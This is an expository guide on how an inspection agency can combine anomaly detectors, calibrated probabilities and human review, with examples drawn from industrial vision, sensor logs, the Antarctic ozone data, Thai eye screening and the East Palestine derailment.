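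Setting a detector's alarm threshold requires enough normal images. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) points out that 150 normal images cannot guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. The highest threshold that can be set from those images is their maximum anomaly score. Even that is too low if all 150 happen to come from the lowest-scoring 99% of the normal population, which has a probability of $0.99^{150}$, or 22%. Getting that risk below 5% takes 299 images. The images must also be independent, so ten photographs from one batch may provide little more information than one.

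When the camera or lighting changes, the organisation can often keep the model and replace only the normal examples it compares new images against. In *Renormaly*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) tested four image models whose ranking accuracy had fallen by 20 to 45 points on average under new conditions. Rebuilding the set of normal examples from just 16 images of the new setup recovered a median of 93% or more of the loss for each model, and at least half of it in 39 of 40 cases. The original set also received 16 extra images, so the gain did not come from having more data. In most cases the models could still detect the defects, and only the comparison examples were out of date. However, somebody has to verify that the items in the 16 new images are sound.

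### Telling a bad picture from a bad product

The spread of high scores across a photograph can help show whether the problem is in the photograph or the object. Noise or dim light affects nearly every patch, whereas a crack affects only the patches it crosses. If most patches in a photograph of a tank score high, the software should request another photograph before anyone investigates the tank. Muhamath cautions that the spread can mislead, since a large defect covers many patches and a reflection may cover only a few. A better test is to use the same camera to photograph an object known to be undamaged, because a high score on that object suggests that the camera is the cause.

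Inputs outside a model's scope are harder to spot from its scores, because the scores may no longer be meaningful. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video, with the threshold set so that the miss and false alarm rates were equal. The detectors scored every frame, but their error rate was 35% on footage from the collection used for training and 50%, no better than chance, on footage from other collections.

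The workflow should therefore check that an input is within the detector's scope before scoring it. Code can compare the camera, site and type of object with those in the training data. For sensor logs, Blakely's procedure divides the record into segments and labels each by the operating state it most resembles, such as steady running, startup or shutdown. It labels a segment "unknown" if no state is clearly closest. Of the 2,796 segments in one test plant's record, 96.4% were steady running and none were startup or shutdown. A detector trained on that record has no basis for judging a startup, so neither an alarm nor the absence of one is informative during a startup.

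### Why most flags are false

Even a detector that works as designed produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose the agency screens 10,000 files, of which 1% are truly faulty. The detector catches 90% of faulty files and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It flags 90 of the 100 faulty files and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, for a total of 585. The chance that a flagged file is faulty is

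$$\frac{90}{90+495} \approx 15\%.$$

A flagged file is still 15 times as likely to be faulty as one picked at random. That justifies a quick check but is far from enough to justify a finding. The same detector would look much better in a test where half the files were faulty, because about 95% of its flags would then be correct. Buyers should ask suppliers what share of the items in their test were faulty.

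Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed faults. The table is based on the assumption that the scores of sound files and faulty files each follow a bell curve, with both curves equally wide and placed to match the figures above.

| Sound files wrongly flagged | Total flags | Faulty files caught | Faulty files missed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,078 | 98 | 2 | 5% |
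| 5% | 585 | 90 | 10 | 15% |
| 1% | 172 | 73 | 27 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 53 | 43 | 57 | 81% |

Moving from the second row to the third saves 413 checks but misses 17 more faulty files. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed fault is and how many flags reviewers can handle. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop looking closely. Only a better detector or a second kind of evidence can improve both columns at once.

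### Testing at an alarm rate people can handle

A ranking score averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. In the surveillance test, catching 90% of anomalous frames meant a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames at ten frames a second. Grouping neighbouring frames into single events would reduce the number of alarms, but a reviewer would still have to watch nearly all the footage.

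Blakely instead fixed the false-alarm rate before looking at any results. A detector that judges a plant's sensors every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day. Blakely took normal records from a simulated chemical process and from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, and altered them to imitate cyberattacks. The changes could take a sensor far from its normal readings, but never outside the limits that the study had set for that sensor. These are the shares of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged at that rate:

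| Alteration | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Earlier readings replayed as live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The classical detectors, including methods that learn which readings normally rise and fall together, did better than the neural networks. Blakely expects the neural networks to do better at plants that often start up, shut down or change products. Flagging 10% of altered readings may be enough to notice an attack that lasts for hours. The large drops in detection rate between simulator and plant are a more serious problem and a good reason to distrust any rate measured only on simulated data. A plain limit alarm, which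 sounds when a value leaves its permitted range, raised no false alarms but detected almost nothing until the alterations became extreme.

### Anomalies that appear only across cases

No detector caught the replayed readings because each one was a genuine reading from a normal day. Only a comparison with earlier records can reveal that the same sequence occurs twice. Suppose the factory's hourly electricity readings are whole numbers with a standard deviation of 2. Two independent readings will match about 14% of the time, but the chance that 24 in a row match another day's is less than one in a billion billion. Someone may have copied the day to hide a shutdown, or an export program may have written it twice. The electricity supplier's copy of the readings would help determine which happened.

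Detectors can also miss a stuck sensor. One of Blakely's detectors scored readings by how fast they changed, and it ranked sensors frozen at a fixed value as less suspicious than healthy ones, which always show some noise. A detector that compared the levels of the readings found the same frozen sensors without error, because they had stuck far from their normal values. Both detectors might miss a sensor that froze at its usual value, so software should also flag readings that vary too little.

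Suppose the factory's last 12 monthly results for chemical oxygen demand have a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/L, although the laboratory's measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 mg/L. Even constant water would give results that scatter by about 3 mg/L. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance of 12 genuine results varying so little is below one in a million. Each result would pass a control chart, so the problem is visible only when the results are examined together. The laboratory may have reported averages, or someone may have made the numbers up.

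Detecting reused photographs also requires comparing pictures across files. Code can find exact copies by computing a digital fingerprint of each file, but resizing or resaving a picture changes its fingerprint. A coarser method shrinks each picture to an 8-by-8 grid and records which of the 64 squares are brighter than average. Two pictures that agree on nearly every square are probably copies. Fixed cameras can produce near-identical pictures without any reuse, so a reviewer should compare details that ought to change between visits, such as foam, shadows and the water level.

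### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

Software can hide a real discovery by treating it as noise, and the Antarctic ozone hole is the standard example. Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, said that its software flagged satellite readings under 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, as possibly wrong but kept them. He was replying to Pukelsheim (1990), who, in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, asked NASA whether the popular version was true. In that version, the software threw out the low readings as errors, and NASA found the hole in its own data only after British scientists published theirs in May 1985.

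The flag had a technical reason. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that the software interpreted the satellite's measurements using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, which covered 200 to 650 units. The software wasn't built to handle values far outside that range, whether or not the ozone was really that low.

When NASA processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, the team noticed a sudden rise in flags. They first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year. After ruling that out, they compared its readings with those of a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which reported a normal 300 units. The station was wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths. New data from the station in October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted its results to a conference.

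Poor communication added to the delay. In October 1983, one of the British scientists wrote to NASA asking whether satellites could confirm readings of around 200 units. The letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments, and there is no record of anyone passing it on.

McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team, and Joe Farman, who led the British work, was less forgiving. In an interview quoted in a comment under Gavin Schmidt (2017), *What did NASA know?*, he recalled that the software had flagged about 70% of one October's data and that nobody had reported how much it set aside. But the conference submission came five months before the British paper, which is strong evidence that NASA found the low values independently. *Seven years of total ozone from the TOMS instrument* (Fleig, Bhartia and colleagues, 1986), an early NASA report on data quality, also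 records the unusually high readings from the South Pole station.

Because NASA had kept the flagged readings, it could extend the standard profiles downwards and reprocess the same data. The rise in flags was also more informative than any single flag. An inspection system should therefore keep the original value behind every flag and count flags by site and month. If the factory's log goes from its usual two flagged hours a month to 60, someone should find out why, even if a reviewer has dismissed each one as meter noise.

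### Teaching a detector that faults are normal

The opposite error is to keep updating the normal examples until they include the fault. Suppose the treatment plant's hourly electricity use falls by 1 kWh each month because its air blowers are wearing out. If the agency recalculates its control chart every month from the month before, the average reading always stays close to the latest mean. After a year, the plant's hourly use has fallen from 40 kWh to 28 without an alarm. If the agency had kept the original limits, the average would have fallen below the lower limit of 34 kWh in the seventh month.

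Learned detectors can learn to treat a fault as normal faster. In the patch method, if a single photograph of a cracked tank cover is stored as normal, every similar crack closely matches it and gets an anomaly score of almost zero. Filtering the training images first helps only with faults that the filter can detect. In *BAAF*, McIntosh and Albu (2026) used a detector to remove anomalies from unlabelled training images. It caught most of the anomalies in the set they examined, but some faulty pills scored well within the normal range and stayed in the training data.

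Work by Cao and colleagues shows that detectors need new normal examples when conditions change. The agency should add an item to those examples only after someone has verified that it is sound. A dismissed alarm is not enough, because the reviewer may have been busy or mistaken. The agency should also keep the original reference set and a collection of known faults, and score both again after every update. If the detector no longer flags a known crack, the update has caused it to treat that crack as normal.

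## Deciding whether to clear, ask for more, refer or escalate

After these checks, the software has a list of missing items, disputed items and unusual readings for each file. The agency needs fixed rules for what happens next. Some problems, called *hard stops*, block automatic clearance regardless of the model's confidence score. The software can clear a file without a hard stop if the chance of a fault is low enough. Files that need a person go to an ordinary reviewer or a senior official, depending on the potential harm.

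| Step | Test | The factory's April file | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is a required item missing? | The phosphorus result has not arrived | Request page 2 from the laboratory |
| 2 | Is a conflict unresolved? | The note and the ledger disagree about 14 April | Refer |
| 3 | Is any input outside the model's scope? | One photograph shows a covered tank, and the model learned from open ones | Refer the photograph |
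| 4 | Is the probability of a fault above the limit? | Past cases put it at 3% after four quiet nights, and the limit is 0.25% | Refer |
| 5 | Could serious harm continue, or does the decision need more authority? | Not so far, but evidence of a forged ledger would change that | Escalate, with a hold on discharge |
| 6 | Did the file pass every test? | No | Clear, if it had |

The software should run every test even after one fails, so that the laboratory and the reviewer can start work on the same day. The finding should be made only after all the results are in.

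Hard stops come first because a model's confidence means little when the file is incomplete or unlike any it has processed. They also catch problems that the model fails to flag. The loan checker at Erste Bank could flag a check for manual review but did so in only 2 of 396. In one application it missed that the new loan had no covenants, which are conditions such as a minimum financial ratio. The file listed covenants from an earlier loan, and according to Voboril, the model could not determine which loan they belonged to. Code that required a loan number beside every covenant would have stopped that file.

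Escalation can be justified without proof. Suppose holding the factory's discharge costs €5,000 and stopping a release of untreated water early prevents €50,000 of damage. The hold is then worthwhile once the probability of such a release passes 10%. At 3%, the reviewer keeps looking into the quiet nights without escalating. If the operator cannot explain them and the ledger turns out to be false, the probability may well pass 10%.

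### Corrections that software may make by itself

Not every discrepancy needs a person. Software may resolve one automatically if four conditions hold:

- The evidence allows only one explanation.
- The organisation approved the rule before the case arose.
- Anyone with authority can reverse the change.
- A log keeps the old value, the new value and the rule.

Clinical trials have worked this way for years. *Data Entry Processes* (2023), guidance published by the Society for Clinical Data Management, allows "self-evident corrections" to trial data without asking the clinic that supplied them. Its examples are obvious spelling errors, conversions where the record states the units, and missing identifiers whose true value is clear. The trial's written conventions must list the permitted corrections, and the clinic must receive a copy of every version. An audit trail records who made each change,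 when and why, along with the previous and current values.

The same conditions separate safe corrections from unsafe ones in the agency's files:

| Discrepancy | Automatic correction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector's note says "14 Arpil" | Yes | Only one month fits |
| The laboratory reports 1.2 mg/L "as phosphate" | Yes, to 0.39 mg/L as phosphorus | The report states the basis, and the conversion is fixed |
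| The same photograph appears twice | Yes, hide one copy | The file keeps both copies |
| A sampling date of 31 April | No | It could be 30 April, 1 May or 13 April |
| A phosphorus result of 5.0 from a site that usually reports 0.5 | No | It could be a misplaced decimal point or a serious violation |

The last row shows why "obvious" needs a strict definition. A misplaced decimal point may be the more likely explanation, but automatically correcting for one would erase the results the agency is looking for.

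Some organisations are stricter. Rules at Royal Papworth Hospital, part of Britain's National Health Service, bar a trial's sponsor from changing anything that the clinic's own staff can change. Correcting even a wrongly formatted patient number requires an authorisation form. This is slow, but it leaves corrections to the people who can check the original record.

### How low the probability of a fault must be

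Step 4 depends on a limit, which the agency can calculate from its costs. The method goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who in 1970 described when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two possible answers. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs $c$, the system answers "no fault" when the probability of a fault is below $c$, answers "fault" when it is above $1-c$, and declines in between. With $c = 0.2$, it declines when the probability is between 20% and 80%.

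Inspection needs a version with unequal costs and imperfect reviewers. Let $p$ be the probability that a file contains a fault, $r$ the cost of a review, $M$ the cost of a missed fault and $d$ the share of faults that reviewers catch. Clearing the file has an expected cost of $pM$. Reviewing it costs $r$, plus the cost of any fault that the reviewer misses too, which is $p(1-d)M$. Clearing is cheaper when

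$$pM < r + p(1-d)M, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{r}{dM}.$$

If a review costs €40, a missed fault costs €20,000 and reviewers catch 80% of faults, the limit is

$$\frac{40}{0.8 \times 20{,}000} = 0.0025,$$

or 0.25%. At that rate, 400 files contain one fault on average. Reviewing them all costs €16,000, and an 80% chance of catching a €20,000 fault is also worth €16,000.

The limit depends heavily on costs that agencies can only estimate. If a missed fault costs €200,000, the limit falls to 0.025%, and if it costs €2,000, the limit rises to 2.5%. An agency that is unsure should set the limit from the high end of its estimates for $M$. The limit also rises when reviewers miss more faults, because each review achieves less. If reviewers caught only 40% of faults, the limit would double to 0.5%. An agency in that position should improve its reviews before it clears more files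 without them.

Chow's upper threshold would also let the machine declare a violation by itself. The agency should not use that threshold. A false accusation mostly harms the factory, so a threshold based on the agency's own losses would give that harm too little weight. Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed many welfare recipients by automatically issuing them false debts.

### Whether the probability can be trusted

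All this assumes that $p$ is right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody knows the exact probabilities in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues reporting that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off.

*Calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. If the software gives 1,000 files a 1% chance of a fault and it is well calibrated, about 10 of them will have one. A common measure is the *expected calibration error*. It sorts $N$ answers into groups by confidence, then averages the gap in each group between accuracy and confidence:

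$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. A good average can still be useless for this purpose. An error of one percentage point sounds small but is four times the agency's limit of 0.25%.

Calibration can also get much worse when the form of the evidence changes. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, asked an older vision model, LLaVA-1.5, 4,500 questions about pictures, then replaced each picture with a written description. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.3%, but confidence stayed high, so the calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.254. Lost detail does not fully explain this change. When the researchers generated a new picture from each description, accuracy recovered to 84.4% and the calibration error fell to 0.149, although the new pictures contained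 only information from the descriptions and what the image generator supplied. An inspector's typed description of a missing site photograph should therefore not satisfy step 1 unless the agency has tested the model on such descriptions.

#### Why the limit takes thousands of cases to support

To check a limit of 0.25%, the agency has to investigate a random sample of the files that the software would clear. If 0.25% of such files were faulty, the chance of finding no fault in $n$ of them would be $0.9975^n$. That chance falls below 5% at 1,197 files, so a sample of that size with no faults would support the limit with 95% confidence.

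A system with a true fault rate of 0.1%, comfortably within the limit, would fail that test about 70% of the time, because a sample of 1,197 files would contain at least one fault. Allowing one fault requires a sample of about 1,900 files, and allowing two requires about 2,500. To give this system an 80% chance of passing, the agency needs about 4,700 files and can allow up to six faults.

The investigations also have to be better than ordinary reviews, because reviewers who miss a fifth of the faults would make the software look safer than it is. The result is only an average. If 90% of the cleared files have a fault probability of 0.05% and the other 10% have one of 2%, the average is 0.245%, just inside the limit, although a tenth of the files should have gone to a person. The agency should separately check any group it has reason to worry about, such as new sites or unusual processes.

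An agency that handles 300 files a year will not collect that evidence before its software and its factories change. It could pool cases with other agencies. Otherwise it should have people review every file and use the software's scores only to decide which to review first.

#### Confident answers that ignore the picture

A high confidence score can also come from a model that has not used the evidence. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tested six open vision models by blurring the part of a picture that a question was about. In 40% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the test, the probabilities of the possible answers hardly changed. The output of the models' image-processing components still reflected the blurring. In one set of these cases, simple classifiers could use that output to tell blurred pictures from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' top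 answers changed in only 2% to 11% of the set.

Zhang shows six examples that three of the models all got wrong with confidence above 0.99. The models wrongly reported visible objects as absent or gave the wrong colour, and blurring the relevant region made almost no difference. No confidence threshold could catch these errors, because they are among the models' highest-confidence answers.

As an extra check, the agency could ask the model whether the tank has foam, blur the tank in the photograph and ask again. If the answer and its confidence stay the same, a person would look at the photograph. But an answer that doesn't depend on the picture is often still correct. On one benchmark that asks whether objects are present, the model Qwen3-VL was wrong in 10.5% of the fifth of cases where it responded least to blurring, and in none of the fifth where it responded most. On another benchmark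 the relationship was reversed. In 10 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the model's ordinary confidence was a better warning of errors than its response to blurring. The blur test is therefore worth running alongside a confidence score, mainly for photographs that could change the finding.

### Methods that learn when to hand over

Chow's rule looks mainly at the machine's uncertainty. *Learning to defer* adds an estimate of how well the person would do on the same case. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, explain, the best rule hands over input $x$ when

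$$P(\text{expert is right} \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_y P(y \mid x),$$

where the right-hand side is the probability of the machine's best answer. If the machine is 70% sure about a scratched valve and reviewers get such cases right 90% of the time, the valve goes to a reviewer. If a photograph is so dark that the machine is 55% sure and reviewers are right half the time, a referral is pointless, and the agency should ask for a new photograph.

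This basic rule counts every error equally, so an agency would have to weight missed violations more heavily. The rule also needs past cases with both the true answer and the expert's answer. Inspection agencies face missing annotations, changes in experts' behaviour and limits on experts' availability, all of which *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists as outside its analysis.

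An expert's accuracy can change even within a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly passed) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore take the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers into account when deciding whether to hand over a case. Their method beat the standard one in simulations where the expert's accuracy drifted. However, it depends on finding out soon afterwards whether the expert was right, which an inspector may not learn for months, if ever.

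*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set includes the truth. For the agency it would work like this:

1. Take $n$ past files with known outcomes. Give each a score for how badly the model's output fitted the true outcome, such as one minus the probability it gave that outcome.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$. Sort the scores from low to high, and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the cut-off.
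3. For a new file, score both "compliant" and "faulty", and keep every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.
4. If only "compliant" remains, the file can go forward. If "faulty" remains, or neither does, it goes to a person.

The set will include the truth at least $1-\alpha$ of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. This requires the new and old files to be like random draws from the same pile. If the camera or the kind of factory changes, the guarantee no longer holds.

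The guarantee is also an average over all files. If 1% of files are faulty, software that labels every file "compliant" is right 99% of the time, so it meets a 99% guarantee while missing every fault. The agency can avoid this by calibrating on faulty files alone. To guarantee that "faulty" stays in the set for 99% of faulty files, it needs at least 99 known examples. At a fault rate of 1%, the agency would have to investigate about 9,900 files to find them, so it still needs thousands of labelled cases.

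### More flags than reviewers

The detector in the earlier example flagged 585 of 10,000 files, 90 of which were truly faulty. If those 10,000 files are a month's intake and the agency can review only 400 a month, 185 flagged files have to wait or go through unreviewed. If they wait, the backlog reaches 2,220 after a year, which is more than five months of work.

If they go through, about 28 of the 185 would be faulty if they were chosen at random, but only about 4 if they were the files with the lowest scores, under the same bell-curve assumptions as before. Reviewers should therefore work from the highest score down, not in order of arrival.

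The cost rule suggests that 400 reviews are far too few. With a limit of 0.25%, about 1,700 of the 10,000 files would need a review. The 401st file in order of score has about a 3% chance of being faulty, so reviewing it saves about €490 on average and costs €40. An agency in this position has a good case for hiring. Raising the threshold until the staff can review every flagged file would hide the shortage, because the files no longer flagged would look as if they had passed.

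#### Ranking discrepancies by their effect

National statistics offices have long had more suspicious survey answers than staff to check them. Their solution is *selective editing*, which ranks each discrepancy by suspicion times influence. Suspicion is the estimated chance that the value is wrong. Influence is how far the published total would move if it were. For a report $i$ with value $x_i$ and expected value $\hat{x}_i$,

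$$\text{score}_i = s_i \times w_i\,|x_i - \hat{x}_i|,$$

where $s_i$ is the suspicion and $w_i$ is the number of sites that the report represents in the total. Suppose the agency is adding up the phosphorus that every factory on the river releases in a year, and each report represents one site:

| Site | Reported | Expected | Suspicion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small workshop | 30 kg | 3 kg | 0.9 | 24 |
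| Medium plant | 150 kg | 250 kg | 0.4 | 40 |
| Large plant | 1,600 kg | 2,000 kg | 0.2 | 80 |

The large plant comes first, even though its figure is the least suspicious, because an error there would change the total most. The workshop's figure is almost certainly wrong, but it hardly affects the total for the river.

It matters for the workshop's own inspection, however. When each file has its own finding, influence has to mean the chance that an error would change that finding. The factory's chemical oxygen demand reading of 62 mg/L would have to be more than 38% too low to hide a violation of the 100 mg/L limit. A phosphorus result of 0.49 against a limit of 0.5 would hide one if it were 3% too low, so a reviewer with time for one query should ask about the phosphorus. The ranking sets the order of work among referred cases and should never override a hard stop.

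#### When the queue changes the rule

When the queue is long, each further referral does more harm because it delays the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this delay in a model where AI answers questions and experts check some of the answers. The system sends an answer to an expert when the expected loss from an error exceeds the combined loss from using the expert's time and adding delay. As the loss from delay grows, the system refers only less reliable answers. When the queue is full, it accepts every answer. That may be tolerable in customer support, but an inspection system should hold findings when the queue is full.

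Saketos and colleagues also address a problem with learning from reviews. Experts never see accepted answers, so the system gets no feedback on whether those answers were right. If the first few reviewed answers of some type happen to be correct, the system may start accepting all answers of that type and get no further reviews that could reveal the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by using the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the evidence. In a run of 50,000 questions, it would assume an accuracy of only 7% after five correct answers out of five, and 88% after 100 out of 100. The calculation assumes that experts are always right, so the same results from real reviewers would justify even less confidence.

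A simpler protection is to review a random share of the files the software clears. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an evaluation of automated eye screening in England in which people assessed every case the software marked as diseased and a random 10% of those it passed. Random checks take time from the files most likely to be faulty, but without them the agency cannot know what faults it is missing.

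### Thai patients with photographs too poor to grade

Reviewers' queues also fill up with cases that should have been handled another way. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on observations of and interviews with nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used Google software to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Photographs too poor to grade led to referrals to a specialist, even when nothing suggested that the patient had eye disease.

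An ungradable photograph is an unreadable item, so the first step should be to ask for more evidence. A nurse can dim the lights, clean the lens and take another picture while the patient is still there, whereas a referral requires the patient to travel and takes up a specialist's appointment. Referral becomes the right choice if the second picture can't be graded either, partly because a cataract can make an eye hard to photograph.

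A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reports 2,412 referrals among 7,651 patients (31.5%) for diabetic eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. An organisation running such a system should count referrals by reason, because better lighting would reduce referrals for ungradable images, while more disease would require more doctors. Specialists in the study also looked at every image as a safety measure, so the software saved them no reading time.

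### An alert that nobody answered

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing failed on a Norfolk Southern freight train in East Palestine, Ohio, and 38 cars left the track. Eleven of them were tank cars of hazardous materials. About 2,100 residents had to leave their homes for five days. Detectors beside the track had measured how much hotter the bearing was than the surrounding air, as the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) describes:

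| Time | Detector | Bearing above air temperature | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:47 | Sebring | 38°F (21°C) | None |
| 20:13 | Salem | 103°F (57°C) | Non-critical, to a monitoring desk only |
| 20:52 | East Palestine | 253°F (141°C) | Critical, to the desk and the train crew |

The train derailed at 20:54, about a minute after the crew heard the critical alert. The desk had received the first alert 41 minutes before the derailment.

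One analyst staffed the desk, working a 12-hour shift from home and watching alerts from the railroad's whole network. At 20:13 the analyst was dealing with critical alerts on three other trains and did not notice the one from Salem. The railroad's procedure for that type of alert was to monitor it, talk to the crew and email the operations centre. The procedure included no deadline, no backup if the analyst didn't respond, and no instructions for what the operations centre should do with the email.

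More staff alone might not have prevented the accident. An analyst who saw the alert would still have had no duty to stop the train, because the railroad required an inspection only when several detectors showed a rising trend. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that the crew might have found the failing bearing if the procedure had required them to stop and inspect the train. NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) also attributes the accident partly to the spacing of the detectors and the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing.

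The train kept moving while the alert went unread, so the lack of a response had the same effect as a decision to clear it. To prevent this, an organisation has to decide in advance who must respond on each route, by when, and what happens if they don't. For the factory, the agency might set these terms:

| Route | Who responds | Deadline | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for page 2 | The laboratory | Five working days | The finding stays on hold and a reviewer takes over the request |
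| Referral of the ledger conflict | The assigned reviewer | Two working days | The case moves to a second reviewer |
| Escalation of a suspected release | The official who can stop the discharge | One hour | A deputy takes over, and an inspector goes to the site |

The action in the last column should depend on which mistake is worse. Holding a finding for another week harms few people, but when a train's bearing is heating up fast, the safer default is to slow or stop the train until someone has looked at the bearing.

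Norfolk Southern has since put two people on the desk and was trying to add a third, according to PBS's *Norfolk Southern botched call to blow open vinyl chloride tanks*. AAR's *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine* reports that in July 2025 the industry lowered the detector reading at which a car must leave service if its bearing is also hotter than the others, from 200°F to 170°F. The reading at Salem was 103°F, so the new threshold would not have stopped the train there. That reading was alarming because the temperature had risen 65°F in 26 minutes, and catching such a rise requires a rule about the change between detectors.

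## Gathering further evidence without biasing the result

The agency's choice of what further evidence to request can bias the finding. Reviewers who look only for signs of what they already suspect will often find some, and anyone allowed to repeat a test until it gives the answer they want will probably get it. The remedy for both problems is to decide what to collect, and how to interpret it, before any results arrive.

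### Choosing the next item

The conflict over 14 April could come from a clerk's error, a misdated note or a falsified ledger. Suppose the reviewer gives these explanations probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30% (all the figures are invented). The most useful item of evidence to gather is one whose result would depend on which explanation is true, so the reviewer estimates how likely each result is under each explanation.

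| Possible result | If the clerk erred | If the note is misdated | If the ledger is false | Time needed | Chance of then naming the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certified copy of the ledger shows the stoppage | 100% | 100% | 100% | One day | 50% |
| The camera's clock dates the photographs to 14 April | 95% | 5% | 95% | Minutes | 66.5% |
| The electricity supplier's data show the production hall running that day | 95% | 5% | 95% | One week | 66.5% |
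| The ledger software shows that someone changed the entry after the visit | 5% | 5% | 80% | One day | 71.5% |

The last column assumes that the reviewer picks the likeliest explanation after seeing the result. If $h$ stands for an explanation and $e$ for a result, the chance of picking correctly is

$$\sum_e \max_h P(h)\,P(e \mid h).$$

For the ledger software, a changed entry would point to a false ledger ($0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$) and an unchanged entry would point to the clerk's error ($0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.475$). These add up to 0.715.

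The certified copy would not help because it would look the same under all three explanations. The photographs should come first because checking them takes minutes. The supplier's data bear on the same question as the photographs, so waiting a week for them makes sense only if someone doubts the camera's clock. Checking both the photographs and the ledger software raises the chance of identifying the right explanation to 87%, if the errors in the two checks are independent. If the photographs date from 14 April and someone changed the entry afterwards, the probability of a false ledger rises from 30% to about 90%, which would justify escalation.

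The order also matters because some evidence can disappear. The reviewer should secure the ledger's change history before asking the manager about the conflict, since a manager who learns of the suspicion could alter the records.

### How inspection agents choose another look

ADClaw, an inspection agent developed by Wu and colleagues, similarly chooses its next check based on a suspected defect, and writes a short program to test for it. In one example, it tested for a missing screw, found that every part was present, and then identified a broken washer from its shape. They report a ranking accuracy of 84.1% on a set of products with missing and misplaced parts, compared with 80.9% for a version that could only choose among ready-made tools. ADClaw also made fewer tool calls per image (4.3 versus 5.0).

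For 3D scans, the agent chooses the angles from which to view the object. These are the shares of the defective area that each method brought into view:

| How the software chose its views | Two views | Four views | Six views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced angles | 56.8% | 74.1% | 83.5% |
| Angles that show the most surface | 62.4% | 80.2% | 88.8% |
| Angles aimed at suspicious areas | 71.3% | 87.6% | 92.4% |

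With six views, angles aimed at suspicious areas showed 91.8% of the whole surface, compared with 94.1% for angles chosen for coverage. A defect in an area that looked normal at first is therefore a little more likely to stay out of view. Reserving at least one view for the rest of the object would reduce that risk.

The software creates these views by redrawing an existing scan, so they cannot show anything the scanner missed. New photographs can show what it missed, and the Hunan University review also suggests changing the lighting, according to 科学网. New lighting can distinguish a scratch from a reflection, because only the reflection moves with the lamp.

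### Retesting until something passes

Suppose a bad batch of medicine has a 30% chance of passing a laboratory test, and it fails the first one. If the manufacturer may run three more tests and accept any pass, the chance of clearing the batch is

$$1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657,$$

or 66%. Nobody has to falsify anything for this to happen. The outcome depends heavily on how many passes the rule requires. The next table assumes that a good batch passes each test 95% of the time and that the results are independent.

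| Rule after a first failure | Bad batches cleared | Good batches cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Any pass in three retests | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| At least two passes in three | 22% | 99% |
| Three passes in three | 3% | 86% |
| Seven passes in seven | 0.02% | 70% |

The same thing can happen when a reviewer reruns an AI model until it clears a file, or when an inspector photographs a tank until one picture looks clean. The agency should set the number of runs or photographs in advance and keep them all.

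The US medicines regulator calls this practice "testing into compliance" and rejects it. Its guidance, FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), covers any result outside the permitted limits. The guidance is not binding, but the regulations behind it require an investigation. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Keep the first result, and keep the tested solutions so that staff can re-examine them.
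2. Look for a specific laboratory error in the calculations, instruments, reference materials and method.
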